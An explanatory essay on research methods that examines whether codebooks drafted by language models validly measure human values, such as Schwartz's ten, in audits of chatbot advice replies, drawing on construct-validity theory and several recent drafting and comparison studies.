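# Machine-Drafted Codebooks and Construct Validity in Value Audits of AI Outputs

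## What a codebook measures in a value audit

Content analysis is a family of methods for turning text into data. Researchers divide the texts into coding units, such as sentences, news articles or whole speeches. Coders, who may be people or programs, read each unit and assign it codes from a list. Each code names a category, such as "protest" or "praise for the government". The researchers then count how many units carry each code and compare the counts across periods or sources. The codebook is the written document that defines the codes and gives the rules for applying them.

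A value audit applies this method to the output of an AI model. Auditors collect replies from a deployed chatbot, code each reply for the values it expresses, and publish the counts. An expressed value is one that is stated or acted on in a reply, as far as a reader can judge from the text. Auditors who code a value are not making a claim about the model's inner states.

An audit might examine a chatbot that people ask for advice about family and work. One user's parents expect her to take over the family pharmacy, but she would rather train as a carpenter. Another user's manager insists on a report template that the user thinks is poor. Each chatbot reply is one coding unit. If auditors code 90 of 200 replies as expressing self-direction, roughly the value of thinking and choosing for oneself, they report a share of 45 percent. The meaning of that figure depends on the codebook. Language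 models can now draft codebooks as well as apply them. A researcher supplies the theoretical texts, and the model returns codes with definitions. A codebook drafted this way may not measure values as the theory defines them.

### The parts of an entry

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) set out a standard codebook format to test how well language models follow political scientists' codebooks. Each entry has a label, a definition of about one sentence, a clarification (the inclusion rule), a negative clarification (the exclusion rule), and examples of texts that fit and texts that do not.

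One entry in a codebook on political violence in Pakistan has the label RIOT. It is defined as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single informal crowd that turns violent. The inclusion rule adds that neither group can be a state force, except in a series of clashes around one event. Under the exclusion rule, students fighting the police belong to a different code, "violent political demonstration". The negative example, a mob that beat police officers after a raid on a gambling den, also belongs to that code. Many English speakers would call that a riot, and the rules are there so that coders use the codebook's definition instead of the everyday one.

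Such rules matter because researchers use the same word for different things. Halterman and Keith point out that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while an older scheme for coding political events does not. A coder given only the word "protest" might follow neither definition.

Codes can come from the data or from a theory. A researcher who starts from the data might read fifty advice replies, notice that many suggest rehearsing a hard conversation, and create a code for that. The code is good if it describes the replies well. A theory-derived code starts from a definition written before its author saw the replies, and it has to fit both that definition and the texts. Many projects start with theory and add codes for whatever it leaves out. Theory-derived codes let auditors connect their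 counts to a wider body of research, but a code can keep the theory's name while coders use it for something else. Construct drift is a change of this kind during drafting, revision or use.

### Schwartz's ten values

Theory-derived codes for values often come from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter written for the European Social Survey, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from three universal requirements: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. The goal behind each value distinguishes it from the others. The table paraphrases these goals and gives some of the specific items Schwartz uses as markers.

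| Value | Central goal | Some marker items |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action: choosing, creating, exploring | creativity, freedom, choosing own goals |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | One's own pleasure | enjoying life, self-indulgence |
| Achievement | Success through competence that others recognise | ambitious, capable |
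| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | authority, wealth |
| Security | Safety and stability for self, relationships and society | family security, social order |
| Conformity | Holding back acts that would upset others or break norms | obedient, honouring parents and elders |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religious ideas | devout, humble |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | helpful, loyal |
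| Universalism | Understanding and protection of all people and of nature | equality, social justice |

The values form a circle in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz describes the circle as a continuum of motivation, in which values closer together have more similar motives and values further apart have more antagonistic ones. Achievement and power are neighbours because seeking success tends to go with seeking authority. Benevolence is across the circle from achievement because seeking success can get in the way of helping people who need help. The pattern can be summarized as two oppositions: self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition, and power and achievement oppose universalism and benevolence. Hedonism is close to both stimulation and achievement.

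Conformity and tradition are so close that they share a wedge in Schwartz's circle of values. Schwartz separates them by what a person defers to. Conformity means deferring to particular people, such as parents and bosses, while tradition means deferring to customs and ideas. Among the advice replies, "Do it, your parents are counting on you" expresses conformity, while "Do it, your family has kept that shop for three generations" is closer to tradition.

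Samples from 67 nations support the circular structure. Researchers in 18 countries also added items they thought the survey had missed, but no eleventh value emerged. This evidence comes from people rating what matters to them, so it does not automatically apply to codes on text. According to Schwartz (2022), people pursue competing values through different acts and at different times. A long chatbot reply can contain several acts, such as advising the would-be carpenter to make up her own mind and, two paragraphs later, advising her to put off the announcement until her father has calmed down. If the coding unit is the whole reply, the codebook has to allow for opposed codes on the same unit.

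### An entry for self-direction

A full entry for the advice replies could run as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | SELF-DIRECTION |
| Definition | The reply treats the user's independent thought or action (choosing, creating, exploring) as a goal worth pursuing. |
| Inclusion rule | Apply the code if the reply recommends, praises or helps with forming one's own judgement, setting one's own goals, making something of one's own or finding things out for oneself. Other codes may apply to the same reply. |
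| Exclusion rule | Do not apply the code if the reply only remarks that the decision is the user's. If it recommends a change for the thrill of it, use STIMULATION. If it recommends initiative as a way to win recognition, use ACHIEVEMENT. If its concern is tolerance for how other people live, use UNIVERSALISM. |
| Positive example | "Before you answer your parents, spend a month in a workshop and work out what you want. Then tell them what you have chosen." |
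| Negative example | "It's your call, of course, but life will be easier if you go along with your father's plan." The opening words are a courtesy; the advice is to comply, so use CONFORMITY. |

The definition doesn't mention parents or managers, because values in this theory hold across situations. Schwartz objects to survey items tied to particular circumstances. He cites research on a well-known four-item scale of materialist values, which found that replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many respondents counted as materialists. A codebook entry that defined self-direction as "advises the user to leave the family business" would have the same weakness.

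The first exclusion changes the count most, because a chatbot can attach "the decision is yours" to almost any advice. If 30 of the 90 replies in the earlier count received the code only because of that phrase, the exclusion lowers the share of coded replies from 45 percent to 30 percent, even though the replies are the same.

### From concept to score

In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) divide measurement into four levels. The top level is the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word such as "independence". Researchers choose and define one of these meanings to form a systematized concept, in this case Schwartz's self-direction. From it they develop indicators, which are any systematic procedures for scoring or classifying cases, including codebook entries. They then apply the indicators to cases to produce scores,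 here a yes or a no for each reply. Odd scores can lead researchers to revise an indicator or even reconsider the systematized concept.

On this account, measurement is valid when the scores can meaningfully be interpreted in terms of the systematized concept. Adcock and Collier keep disputes about the background concept separate from questions of measurement validity. A critic who thinks ten values are too few is questioning the choice of concept, and may prefer *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, which divides the same circle into 19. The objection that the code picks up polite disclaimers is about measurement.

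A machine draft enters between the second level and the third, when the researcher has chosen the theory and the model writes the entries. The danger comes from the first level. A language model's training text uses "independence" in many senses, so a draft may follow the word's ordinary meaning where the theory departs from it. Halterman and Keith hold that researchers cannot bypass or automate the preparation of a codebook. Their experiments do not test this claim, because all three codebooks came from human researchers.

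The alternative to a machine-drafted codebook is often no codebook at all. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined 50 measurement tasks from 27 papers in leading journals. In 29 tasks, the researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase for the concept, without defining it. The prompts for only four tasks included a detailed definition with inclusion and exclusion criteria. Desai and colleagues warn that without such a definition, control of the concept passes from the researcher to the model. A machine-drafted codebook carries the same risk, but it at least records the model's interpretation of the concept, so someone who knows the theory can object to it.

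### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity becomes an issue whenever no available criterion fully defines the thing to be measured. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but the test could be measuring proneness to anxiety or, perhaps, academic ambition. Choosing between these interpretations requires more evidence. In their example, the test also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which favours anxiety over ambition.

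Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the codes as measures of the construct. Later theory extends the concept beyond people, so it can apply to chatbot replies. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) uses "score" for any coding of observed regularities, including those in objects such as artistic products. It also treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, so nobody can certify a codebook as valid once and for all. For example, the self-direction code might support the claim that 30 percent of replies recommend independence, but not the claim that the chatbot makes its users more independent.

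Messick names two ways to fail. An instrument can be too narrow, as when an entry for self-direction covers choosing and forgets creating and exploring. It can also take in something foreign to the construct, such as the courteous disclaimer. He distinguishes six kinds of evidence, which translate to a value audit roughly as follows:

- Content evidence shows that the entries cover all the important parts of the construct and stay within its boundaries.
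- Substantive evidence shows that coders arrive at a code by weighing what the reply recommends, and not by spotting the word "choose".
- Structural evidence shows that the way codes combine into scores fits the structure of the theory, here the circle.
- Generalizability evidence shows that a code means the same for work as for family, and in the hands of different coders.
- External evidence shows that a code agrees with other sound measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and stays distinct from measures of related ones (discriminant validity).
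- Consequential evidence concerns the effects of using the scores, and whether any harm traces back to faulty measurement.

Reliability, by contrast, is the consistency of coding across coders or repeated runs, whether or not the coding is right. Krippendorff, whose alpha coefficient is a common measure of reliability, observes in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that unreliable data reduce the chance of reaching valid conclusions. But high reliability does not guarantee valid conclusions. If two coders both wrongly count "it's your call" as self-direction, they will agree on all 30 of the disputed replies while miscoding them all.

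Methodologists disagree on whether inconsistency by itself makes scores invalid. Adcock and Collier describe some who treat random error as separate from validity, since noisy scores may still be correct on average, and others who consider reliability necessary for validity but not sufficient. The second view is stronger for yes-or-no codes, because random errors can shift the average. Suppose that 60 of the 200 replies truly express self-direction and that coders get one reply in ten wrong at random. On average, they correctly code 54 of the 60 and wrongly add 14 of the other 140, so they report 68 replies, or 34 percent instead of 30.

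### What an expert-built codebook guarantees

Researchers usually assume that an expert-built codebook has definitions that follow the theory, boundaries drawn by someone who understands the neighbouring values, and correct examples. These assumptions are reasonable, and they explain why an expert codebook is the natural standard for judging a machine draft. In Messick's terms, though, expert judgement mainly supplies content evidence. He also insists on evidence that the intended processes take place when people use the instrument.

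Codebooks written by experts also contain mistakes. In the Pakistan codebook, as Halterman and Keith present it, one example labels as RIOT an attack by rivals in a land dispute that killed a man and injured his brother. The definition requires sizeable groups or a crowd, and the example mentions neither. Desai and colleagues also found underspecified concepts in codebooks for human annotators, although people can fill some of the gaps from shared training and discussion. In 22 of the 27 papers they examined, researchers checked the model against an accepted measurement of the same concept, most often human annotations. Desai and colleagues write that relying on that check alone "risks laundering past poor conceptualizations" into new systems.

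Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem in clinical testing. A psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing test are compulsively rigid, and checks the test against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be at least as good a sign of rigidity. Unless the psychiatrist's judgements have already been shown to measure the trait well, a disagreement between the test and the ratings does not show which is wrong. The same is true when a machine-drafted codebook and an expert codebook disagree about a reply.

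A measure can eventually replace the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because their readings tracked how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, giving melting points that barely varied from sample to sample, and physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why. When a thermometer and touch disagree, people now trust the thermometer. A machine-drafted codebook could in principle surpass an expert one in the same way, but resemblance to the expert's version would not be enough to show it.

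## Drafting a codebook from theoretical texts

A researcher can get a codebook from a language model with a one-sentence prompt that names a theory and asks for codes. The model returns labels, definitions and examples that look finished, but their quality depends on which theoretical texts the researcher uses, how they give those texts to the model, whether they add a sample of the texts that coders will read, how many times they repeat the run, and how they combine the drafts into one codebook.

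### The drafting procedure

The choice of texts determines which version of a theory the codebook will measure. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a "theory-first" approach, in which researchers state the construct, its boundaries and its dimensions before they write criteria for a model to apply. In Schwartz's ten-value theory, humility is a marker of tradition, but in the nineteen-value theory it is a separate value. A researcher who gives the model texts on both versions may get a draft with two codes for the same humble reply.

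A researcher can give the model the theory's name, citations to the works, or their full text. If given only the name, the model relies on its training, which may include decades of commentary and applications as well as the original work. That can make a draft more practical, but a reviewer can't tell which account of the theory it came from. With the full text in the prompt, the reviewer can trace each definition to a passage. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used full texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* to write codebooks for 14 political science studies, most of which had not published their own. They read each article, uploaded it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and asked for a definition of at most ten words and equally short rules for yes, no and borderline cases. They checked every component against the article and corrected it where necessary.

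With sample data, the model can quote real examples instead of inventing them, and it can leave out codes that make no sense for the material. But it may also leave out codes for things the sample happens not to contain. The drafting prompt in *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) requires the model to base every code on the sampled interviews and forbids it to add codes that unseen data might need. This rule suits their project, which looks for themes in interviews from one organisation, but it would damage a value audit. If none of 50 sampled replies expresses hedonism, a model following the rule drops the code, and the auditors can no longer report that hedonism is rare or absent.

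Researchers also have to keep the drafting sample separate from the reference sample, the expert-coded texts they hold back for testing. Otherwise the examples in the codebook reveal the correct codes for some of the test texts.

A model can produce different codes each time it runs, so researchers often run the same prompt three times, usually with the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, set to zero. They can keep every code that appears in any run, which guards against omissions but lets in duplicates, or only the codes that recur, which gives a tidier list but may drop a code the theory needs. Recurrence is evidence that a code is stable, but not that it fits the theory, since a model can repeat the same misreading in all three runs.

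In the last step, people consolidate the drafts by dropping codes that do not fit the data and merging codes that coders could not tell apart. Each merged code needs a new definition, which can leave out part of the theory.

### From two theories to eleven codes

Zambrano, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Data Plus Theory Equals Codebook*, tested several of these choices with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Their first study concerned self-regulated learning, or how students plan, monitor and adjust their own work, and used two theories. Zimmerman divides the process into forethought, performance and self-reflection. Winne and Hadwin describe four stages: defining the task, setting goals and planning, carrying out the plan, and adapting it if it fails. The data were 955 utterances from 15 students who thought aloud while solving chemistry or logic problems in tutoring software.

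The researchers first gave GPT-4o only the references for the two theoretical works. They ran the prompt three times and kept every code from any run, merging two codes only if their names and definitions clearly matched. The draft covered all three of Zimmerman's phases and three of Winne and Hadwin's four stages, but had no code for the remaining stage, defining the task.

The draft also contained near-duplicates. Self-Monitoring, Task Monitoring, Metacognitive Awareness and Reflective Thinking are different concepts, but the researchers could not reliably tell their examples apart. Other codes were clear but matched nothing in the data. Imitation and Social Environment, for example, are part of the theory, but these students worked alone. For one such code, GPT-4o invented the example of a student who copies a classmate's use of flashcards. A student could have mentioned a past experience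 like this, but none did.

Next, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same theoretical references together with all 955 utterances and asked it to refine the codebook. The table shows some of the codes at each of the three steps.

| Theory only | Theory and data | After human refinement |
|---|---|---|
| (no code) | Understanding the Task; Task Understanding | Understanding the Task |
| Goal Setting; Strategic Planning | Goal Setting; Strategic Planning | Planning & Goal Setting |
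| Self-Monitoring; Task Monitoring; Metacognitive Awareness; Reflective Thinking | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Self-Evaluation; Outcome Evaluation | Error Identification; Outcome Evaluation; Process Evaluation | Error Identification |
| Self-Efficacy | Self-Efficacy; Emotional Regulation | Emotional Regulation & Perseverance |
| (no code) | Trial and Error | Trial and Error |
| Imitation; Social Environment | (no code) | (no code) |

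The data helped GPT-4o fill the gap at task definition, replace the four monitoring codes with one, and drop the codes that could not occur. But GPT-4o also introduced new duplicates. Understanding the Task was supposed to mean trying to grasp the problem, and Task Understanding to mean having grasped it, but their examples used much the same words. In one, a student worked out how many hydrogen atoms are in a quantity of water, and in the other, a student worked out a number of CO2 molecules. Error Identification shared its example sentences with both evaluation codes.

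Two of the researchers then merged and removed codes until 11 remained. They found no invented quotations among the examples GPT-4o had drawn from the data. They added no codes of their own because they wanted to evaluate the model's proposals.

The final codebook is easier to apply than the drafts, but narrower than the theories. In Zimmerman's model, self-efficacy is a person's belief in their own abilities, and it affects the goals they set. GPT-4o proposed a code for it in both steps. The researchers merged it into Emotional Regulation & Perseverance, which they define as perseverance and determination despite difficulty, ambiguity or frustration. After the merge, no code clearly fits a student who calmly remarks, before starting, that she is good at this kind of problem. The evaluation codes are also narrower than the theory. Learners in Zimmerman's model judge their successes as well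 as their failures, but Error Identification covers only mistakes. A student's check that finds a result correct might be coded as Monitoring or not coded.

One example sentence, in which a student plans to make notes so as not to forget "the 6" again, illustrates Systematic Strategy in the draft but Strategy Adjustment in the final codebook. Both readings are reasonable, which suggests that the boundary between using a strategy and changing one still needs a rule.

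### Four ways to give the model a theory

The second study used a more abstract theory, Hidi and Renninger's account of how interest develops in four phases. The phases are triggered situational interest, which is brief and usually prompted by the surroundings; maintained situational interest; emerging individual interest; and well-developed individual interest, which sustains itself. The data were 144 interviews with 14 middle-school students who explored astronomy in Minecraft at a five-day summer camp.

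Zambrano and colleagues first repeated the procedure from the study of self-regulated learning. Given only the reference, GPT-4o turned the four phases into four codes in every run. These codes match the theory, but a coder can hardly use them, because a phase extends over time and the coder sees a single remark. Adding the interviews made the codes more specific, but some of the examples were wrong. For example, under Social Challenges, GPT-4o quoted an interviewer asking whether a student's brother disliked the sinking gravel, but the student had replied that the brother was helping a lot.

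The researchers therefore compared four prompts, all of which included the interviews:

- The "no theory" prompt asked for codes grounded in the interviews alone.
- The "theory named" prompt told GPT-4o to build on Hidi and Renninger's four-phase model.
- The "references given" prompt cited the original article on the model and a later article that presents a survey of situational interest.
- The "full papers" prompt included the complete text of both articles.

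The last three prompts also asked GPT-4o not to rely only on the theory's major categories. Running each prompt three times produced 12 codebooks. Two of the researchers sorted all the proposed codes into a reference codebook of 15 codes. Five raters reread the original article and scored one codebook per prompt on seven five-point scales, without knowing which prompt had produced which codebook. The table gives their mean ratings, followed by the code counts.

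| | No theory | Theory named | References given | Full papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical alignment | 2.80 | 3.60 | 2.80 | **4.60** |
| Usefulness | 3.40 | **4.40** | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| Clarity of definitions | 4.00 | **4.20** | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| Match of examples to definitions | 3.80 | **4.40** | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| Concreteness | 3.20 | **3.80** | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| Exhaustiveness | 3.60 | **4.40** | 3.60 | 4.00 |
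| Complementarity (low redundancy) | 3.00 | **3.80** | 2.60 | 3.20 |
| Reference codes found in any run, of 15 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| Reference codes found in all three runs | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 |

Full papers gave the codebook that raters found closest to the theory and hardest to apply. Naming the theory won on the other six scales. It also gave the most consistent results, with the same 11 reference codes in each run. Giving references found 14 codes, but only eight of them appeared every time. (Elsewhere the paper puts the full-papers prompt at 11 consistent constructs instead of nine.)

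Raters gave the theory-named codebook the highest score for exhaustiveness, even though it lacked four of the 15 reference codes. They thought its broader codes already covered most of the missing ones, such as Exploration and Scientific Questioning. Sense of Achievement, the code for students' pride in what they have done, was also missing, but the paper does not give it as an example of a code that was covered.

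The alignment score for full papers was high because GPT-4o again used the four phases as codes, despite the instruction, and the raters rewarded it for that. The rating form asked how well a codebook fits the "principles and stages" of the model, which favours a draft that lists the stages. The same raters agreed that coders would struggle to recognise those stages in the data. A code can repeat the theory's definition accurately and still fail to measure the construct if nothing in the coding unit shows whether the definition applies.

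Naming the theory has a different weakness. The drafts made this way included codes for building, humour and appreciation of how things look in the game. These describe the interviews well, but the theory does not assign a joke or a well-designed house to a phase of interest. The researchers dropped the later three phases from the reference codebook and kept the first as Triggered Curiosity. Anyone using these codes to draw conclusions about how interest develops has to work out how they relate to the phases.

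Zambrano and colleagues suggest that including two full articles either overloaded the prompt, so that GPT-4o lost track of the instruction, or led the model to confine itself to concepts in those articles. They suggest that the prompt with references did poorly because the model had only citations, without the text, and relied on incomplete knowledge. They did not test these explanations. The theory-named prompt also mentions only the four-phase model, while the other two theory prompts add the survey article, so some of the difference in results could come from that article rather than from how the model received the theory.

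### Omissions and raters

The researchers built the reference codebook, which they call their gold standard, only from GPT-4o's own codes, so it cannot be used to find codes the model never proposed. Suppose a complete codebook for this theory and these interviews needs 20 codes, and GPT-4o misses the same five under every prompt. The reference then has 15 codes, and a draft that contains them all scores 15 out of 15 even though it has only 75 percent of the codes it needs.

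The researchers caught one omission because they knew the interviews. When they repeated their original procedure on them, they noticed that students often reasoned scientifically and that GPT-4o had no code for it. The later prompts did produce codes for scientific reasoning, so it entered the reference. An omission that nobody noticed and no prompt repaired would not have shown up in the study.

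The paper acknowledges this danger. It warns that if a prompt fails to bring up a relevant construct, researchers who do not know their data may never consider it, and it reports that different prompts led to different refined codebooks. It advises researchers to read part of the data and draft a codebook independently before looking at the machine's version. That is a sound precaution, but the study did not compare its own machine draft with an independent codebook. One was available for the self-regulated learning transcripts, because human coders had already applied a codebook based on Winne and Hadwin's theory to them in earlier work by several of the same researchers.

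The raters were five of the paper's eleven authors. They knew the theory and the type of data, as the task required, and saw the codebooks in random order. But they may have easily guessed which prompt produced a codebook that listed the four phases. With five raters, small differences mean little. Average clarity was 4.20 when the prompt named the theory and 4.00 when it gave no theory, a gap equal to one rater changing a score by one point. The differences between naming the theory and supplying full papers were larger, at five points in total on alignment and seven on concreteness. The raters scored only one codebook per prompt, so the ratings do not show how much another run would have changed the scores.

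### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models may not share its failure to follow one instruction in a very long prompt. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this question, although neither repeats the four-prompt comparison.

The closest study is *Does the TalkMoves Codebook Generalize to One-on-One Tutoring and Multimodal Interaction?* by Luca Focsan, Abijuru Kamikazi and colleagues (2026). They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten tutoring transcripts and a prompt that named Accountable Talk, a theory of productive classroom discussion. They ran the prompt three times and refined the results by hand. Two experienced educators then rated the resulting codebook and an expert-built one for the same theory. The machine-drafted codebook scored 3.0 for fidelity to the theory and 4.75 for ease of use, while the expert-built one scored 4.5 on both.

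This looks like the same trade-off, but the data may explain part of it. The theory describes whole classrooms, while the transcripts came from one-to-one tutoring, where no student can respond to a classmate, so codes about classmates were bound to disappear. Other changes are harder to justify. The expert codebook's Making a Claim, which stresses justification, became the narrower Stating Answer. The machine-drafted codebook also had no code for revoicing, in which a tutor reformulates what a student has said, although at least one of the two educators found it in the chat sessions.

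Tamme and colleagues compared eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Each model drafted one codebook for each of six interview topics, using the same prompt and the same 15 interviews per topic. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 15 codes per codebook and DeepSeek's v4-pro averaged 25. On workload, Opus 4.8 had separate codes for overall sustainability, working hours, the causes of workload, protected time, and stress. GPT-4.1 had three codes and divided the topic differently.

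The models' codes also differed in type of measurement. For interviews on employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated 15 of its 16 codes as ordered scales, such as low to high, while DeepSeek's model treated none of its 27 that way. In a value audit, this choice determines whether auditors record only that a reply expresses self-direction or also how strongly.

These prompts contained no theory. Each model also drafted each codebook only once, so chance may explain some of the variation. Still, the results suggest that newer models divide up the same material differently. A researcher who repeats a prompt three times with one model does not find out what another model would have proposed.

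### Famous, obscure and contested theories

The theories in both of Zambrano and colleagues' studies are decades old and have thousands of citations. Before the experiments, the team checked that GPT-4o could summarise them correctly. If a model's training data includes textbooks, reviews and applied studies that discuss a theory, it contains restatements and illustrations of the theory's concepts in many settings, which are useful material for definitions and examples. Zambrano and colleagues expect that newer or less well-known theories may require the full papers, but they did not test any.

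The study by Nakamura and colleagues includes the obscure concept of climate securitization, the framing of climate change as a threat to international security. Even specialists find it difficult to define. GPT-5.5 drafted the codebook from the full article. The codebook's borderline rule covers speeches that discuss rising seas or threats to existence but do not treat climate change as a matter for security institutions. That distinction comes from the theory, and someone who knew only the everyday meaning of "security" would probably miss it.

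Three doctoral students applied the codebook to 100 texts. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 the level expected by chance. This was the sixth highest among the 14 concepts. Subject experts also coded some of the texts, and the researchers found no systematic sign that the students disagreed with the experts more than with one another. A model can therefore draft a workable codebook for an obscure concept if it receives the article and people check the result. The study does not show how well GPT-5.5 would have drafted the codebook from the concept's name alone.

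Familiar words did not guarantee a clear code. Alpha was -0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which most readers would think they understand. GPT-5.5 had worked under the same ten-word limits for that code. When the researchers rewrote another codebook with clearer definitions and fuller rules, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Ten words per rule is probably too few for concepts that closely resemble others.

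A famous theory can also be contested, in which case its name refers to several versions. The model's training data includes all of them, along with popular accounts that match none. Zambrano and colleagues warn that a model without theoretical guidance may fall back on such folk theories. Naming the theory reduces this risk but does not specify which version the researcher means, so a theory's fame helps most when the accounts in the training data agree.

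### Drafting from a theory of values

Schwartz's theory is very well known, so models have had ample opportunity to learn it. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including a 40-item survey of Schwartz's values. They blanked out the key word in each item and asked the models to fill it in. Across the four questionnaires, models succeeded 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 79 percent. The models also almost perfectly matched items to the traits or values those items measure. Signs of prior exposure were stronger for the values survey than for a questionnaire on moral foundations, another common source of codes for moral language.

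This makes it likely that a model can name the ten values and describe each one, but it is weaker evidence that it can distinguish similar values. Matching a survey item to its value may need only ordinary reading, since an item about being rich obviously belongs with power. A codebook needs less obvious distinctions, such as the one Schwartz makes between conformity and tradition.

Codes with everyday names are also difficult because a model may rely on the word's ordinary associations. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) describes a model coder that was given all the moral foundations at once and applied the code "authority" far too often. Only 13 to 19 percent of the comments it marked expressed authority in the theory's sense. That error occurred in coding, but a model drafting definitions of "power", "security" and "tradition" could bring the same associations into the codebook.

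de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski (2025), in *Value Lens*, have tried the procedure on Schwartz. They gave a language model two articles, one on the ten-value theory and one on the nineteen-value version, and had it write a description, tags and examples for each value. Experts reviewed the draft and added tags and examples of their own. A model coder, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, then applied the result to 7,600 short texts from a dataset that already carried labels for the nineteen values. About a quarter of the labels it assigned agreed with the dataset, and it found about half of the labels it should have found.

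Results varied widely between values. The system's F1 score, which combines those two kinds of accuracy and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69 for universalism towards nature and 0.54 for tradition, but 0.16 for self-direction of thought and 0.10 for personal security. The best competing system, which did not use this draft, scored 0.15 for self-direction of thought, so that value may be hard to detect in these texts with any method. But it scored 0.42 for personal security, so the first system's low score on that value could come from the machine-drafted description or from the model that applied it. Running the same model with an expert-written description would help to separate these two causes, but de la Cruz Fernández and colleagues report no such run.

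An audit of advice replies can avoid part of the conflict between alignment and usability. In the interest study, the theory's own categories made poor codes because a single remark cannot show a phase. Schwartz, however, defines each value by a goal, and a single chatbot reply can recommend a goal. The researcher can therefore fix the ten labels and take their definitions directly from Schwartz's text, so the model does not invent them. The model then proposes inclusion rules, exclusion rules and examples from a sample of replies. All ten codes stay in the codebook, even if the sample does not illustrate some of them. Zambrano and colleagues did not test this division of work, but it uses the theory and the data for the parts of an entry where each helped most in their studies.

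A reviewer who knows the theory can then check the draft clause by clause. Suppose the model proposes this inclusion rule for tradition: "The reply encourages the user to respect the wishes of parents or elders." In Schwartz's theory, deferring to parents or elders is conformity, though many people would call such advice traditional. A coder who followed the rule would consistently miscode the reply to the would-be carpenter, "Do it, your parents are counting on you", as tradition.

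## Comparing a machine draft with an expert codebook

A reviewer who checks a draft clause by clause can catch a wrong rule for coding tradition, but may not notice that a code is missing. An expert-built codebook for the same theory makes such gaps easier to find, as long as its writers did not see the machine's version first. Researchers compare two codebooks mainly by matching their codes, asking experts to rate both without knowing which is which, or coding the same texts with both and checking whether the conclusions change.

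### Matching the codes

For each expert code, the researcher looks for machine codes with the same meaning. An expert code with no counterpart is an omission, and a machine code with no counterpart is an addition. In a split, several machine codes divide one expert code. In a merge, one machine code covers several expert codes.

Suppose an expert codebook has one code for each of Schwartz's ten values, and a model, given no fixed list of labels, has drafted ten codes for the advice replies. The match table might look like this.

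| Expert code | Machine code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Autonomy; Creativity | Split |
| Stimulation | Novelty and Challenge | Match |
| Hedonism | (no code) | Omission |
| Achievement | Ambition | Match |
| Power | Status and Influence | Match |
| Security | Safety and Stability | Match |
| Conformity | Respect for Family and Custom | Merge |
| Tradition | Respect for Family and Custom | Merge |
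| Benevolence | Caring for Others | Match |
| Universalism | Fairness and Tolerance | Match |
| (no code) | Open Communication | Addition |

Six of the ten expert codes have a one-to-one match among the ten machine codes, so recall and precision are both 0.6, as is F1, their harmonic mean. If the researcher also counts splits and merges as matches, nine codes in each codebook have a match, and all three figures rise to 0.9.

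Real comparisons are just as sensitive to the matching rule, so a match score means little unless the researcher also publishes the rule. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-written and expert-written scoring rubrics (checklists of criteria for grading an answer). F1 was around 0.5 when a model rated how similar the criteria were, and as low as 0.1 when a pair counted as a match only if one criterion logically implied the other.

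The researcher also has to decide how to interpret codes that appear only in the machine draft. *RubricRAG* (2026), another study of rubrics, counts machine criteria without a close match in the reference rubric as "hallucinations", which treats anything the expert left out as an error. *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (2024) instead treats human and machine coders as one team and does not take the human result as the truth. Pooling the codes in the table above would give 11 concepts, with each codebook covering ten. That comparison is fair for codes that come from data, but it would mislead in a value audit. Schwartz's theory includes hedonism, so the machine draft has a real gap, but the theory has no separate value for open communication, so the expert codebook does not.

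Matched categories can also differ in content. If Fairness and Tolerance covers people but not the protection of nature, it is narrower than universalism, even though the two are listed as a match in the table. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports a similar problem in rubrics for financial research. The rival systems it tested named most of the experts' criteria but left out the figures that a correct answer had to contain.

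### Rating both codebooks blind

In a blind rating, experts receive both codebooks in the same format, with nothing to identify the source, and score them or choose the better one. For *FinAutoRubric*, analysts chose between two anonymised rubrics for each query, one written by experts and one by the system.

Experts who rate a machine draft can credit a useful addition or penalise a vague definition, which a match table cannot do. They should score fidelity to the theory separately from ease of use, because the two can differ, as they did in the tutoring study by Luca Focsan and colleagues.

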